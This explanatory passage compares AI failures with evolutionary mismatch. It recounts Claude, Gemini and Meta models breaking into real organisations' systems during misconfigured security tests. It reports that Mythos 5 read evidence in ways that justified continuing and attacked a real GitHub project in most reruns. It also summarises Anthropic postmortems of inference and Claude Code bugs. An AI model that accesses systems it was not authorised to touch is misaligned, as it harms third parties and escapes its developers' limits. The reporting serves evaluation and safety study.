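Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure that is harder to classify. Anthropic tests how well its Claude language models can break into computers by asking them to find a hidden piece of information in the network of a fictional company. During some of these tests, three models gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet connection open.

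In July 2026, Anthropic regarded this as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because their written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the simulation. On that account, the models misread the world. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed, which had relied on what the models wrote. Its researchers had since rerun the models from various points in the original records, after editing the evidence in front of them. The three models turned out to differ:

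- Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It seems to have misread what it was allowed to do.
- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped once it recognised the mistake, but in most reruns it continued, so stopping may have been luck.
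- Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when there was stronger evidence that the systems were real, but its actions hardly changed. This looks like a wrong response to a partly correct reading. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Mythos 5 fits Cofnas's classification badly. The categories assume that an animal first represents its situation and then acts on it, but Mythos 5's course of action seems to have influenced how it represented its situation. When other copies of the model saw the same pieces of evidence one at a time, they were much more likely to judge them to be real. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

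It is also unclear what failed. Cofnas compares a trait with the effect it was selected for. If training had rewarded Mythos 5 only for completing tasks, its persistence would have worked as it did in training, and nothing would have failed in his sense, however harmful the result. If training also rewarded staying within permitted limits, that part of the training failed to carry over. Anthropic searched its training data for a cause of the biased reasoning and did not find a single one.

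### Three faults in one AI service

An AI service can also fail when the model's weights are unchanged. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

The software that assigns requests to servers sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August unintentionally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first message, so some users received poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

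On 25 August, engineers misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A feature meant to speed up these servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates software into instructions for a particular chip. To choose the next token, Claude considers only the most probable ones, taking them in order until their probabilities add up to at least a set total, such as 0.99. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, it keeps the first three and picks one of them at random.

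In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from this list, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations that used different number formats. For example, a probability of 0.4004 becomes about 0.40039 in BF16. If one step finds the highest probability in a 32-bit format and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, the most probable token is dropped.

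On 26 August 2025, the engineers corrected the formats and removed the workaround, which then seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results.

| Fault | Models affected | Services affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own (up to 16% of the model's requests), Amazon's (up to 0.18%), Google's (under 0.0004%) | Software that distributes requests |
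| TPU misconfiguration | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | Server settings |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own | Translation of the program for the chip |

The different rates across services at first made diagnosis harder, because the three faults overlapped and users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Once engineers had separated the faults, the differences became useful evidence, because a fault that appears on one service but not on another running the same model is unlikely to come from the model's weights. The engineers ended the TPU errors by reversing recent changes.

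The best evidence about the compiler bug came from a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct results on ordinary processors. This is close to the ideal test for an implementation-specific failure, because the program and the input stay the same. The code doesn't show that the chips were defective, because a chip can carry out every instruction correctly and still give a wrong answer if the compiler has produced the wrong instructions.

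The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and models, and could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### When the product changes around the model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults, from March and April 2026. They affected the programming assistant Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, through which other companies' software uses the same models. Engineers could therefore rule out the servers and look for the cause in the products.

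First, Anthropic reduced how much the models reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users found the answers less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. The models had less computing time only because a setting had changed.

A change meant to save computation was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning with every later message. The model kept working without its reasons for earlier decisions, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause.

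Third, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of answers after weeks of internal testing found no problem. When users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and measured the effect of each removal on a broader set of tests. In one of these tests, the length limit lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Because everything else stayed the same, this comparison identified the cause much more directly than the complaints could.

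The source of the memory problem depends on whether the learner is defined as the model or the whole product. The model lacked the deleted text, and a better model would have lacked it too. The product had the text and deleted it, which engineers could fix by correcting the code. A component can therefore be unable to avoid an error that the system containing it could easily avoid.

### The same kind of incident at several companies

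Google, like Anthropic, has had a model enter real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

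Engadget also reports that the same contractor, Irregular, worked with all three companies and attributes the incidents to mistakes in its test setup. Irregular said that a fictional company's name had overlapped with a real internet address, and that some tests accidentally had internet access.

Several developers had such incidents, so a mistake in one company's training probably doesn't explain them all. But the incidents aren't independent. The models faced similarly flawed tests from the same contractor, and their developers use similar training methods, such as rewarding models for completing tasks. The behaviour could therefore have a common cause without being universal.

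The contractor's tests can't explain everything, at least for Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model also tried to attack a real software project when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. Researchers later reran several models from the same point in the record of that test. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The behaviour in that situation therefore depended on the model, but the comparison does not show which difference between the models was responsible.

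The number of incidents doesn't show how likely a model is to fail in a misconfigured test. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet and found unauthorised access in six, about one in 23,500. But most of those runs may not have presented the same opportunity, and the review missed a group of runs that included another incident. When Anthropic built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the models wrote, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

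Google doesn't consider the Gemini incidents misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) because Gemini stopped when it determined that the companies were real. Three stops in three runs are weak evidence that it would reliably stop, because a model that stopped half the time would still stop in all of three independent runs 12.5% of the time. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped in its only recorded incident, but it usually continued in the reruns.

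### From an observed failure to its source

Observation can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Users noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic's tests detected them, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes and so still scored well. Before the security incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Field studies also show the harm a failure does, such as the nests that flycatchers lose in logged forest.

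But the same observation often fits several explanations. Griffiths and Bourrat describe two for the rise in type 2 diabetes. In the first, people inherited genes suited to scarce food. In the second, a fetus whose mother is poorly nourished develops a metabolism suited to scarcity, which becomes harmful if the child grows up with plenty of food. Both predict more diabetes when food becomes plentiful, so the rise alone can't show which is correct. Only the second predicts that, among people with similar genes, risk will vary with their mothers' nutrition.

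Restoring the old conditions is another way to test a suspected mismatch. *Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus, 2018) describes the theory that some immune diseases became common after industrialised countries eliminated parasitic worms, which had helped regulate people's immune systems. Countries with and without these worms also differ in diet, medicine and much else, so comparing their disease rates can't isolate the cause. Researchers have proposed treating patients with worms, and controlled trials of that treatment would provide better evidence.

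Insects circle lamps because the light misleads them about which way is up, according to *Why Flying Insects Gather at Artificial Light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024). Insects normally orient themselves by keeping their backs to the brighter sky, and high-speed video showed that they also turn their backs to a lamp. Near a lamp, this reflex tilts them and keeps them circling, and an insect that flies directly over the lamp may flip upside down and fall. If this is right, the common explanation that insects confuse the lamp with the moon and misjudge their direction of travel is mistaken.
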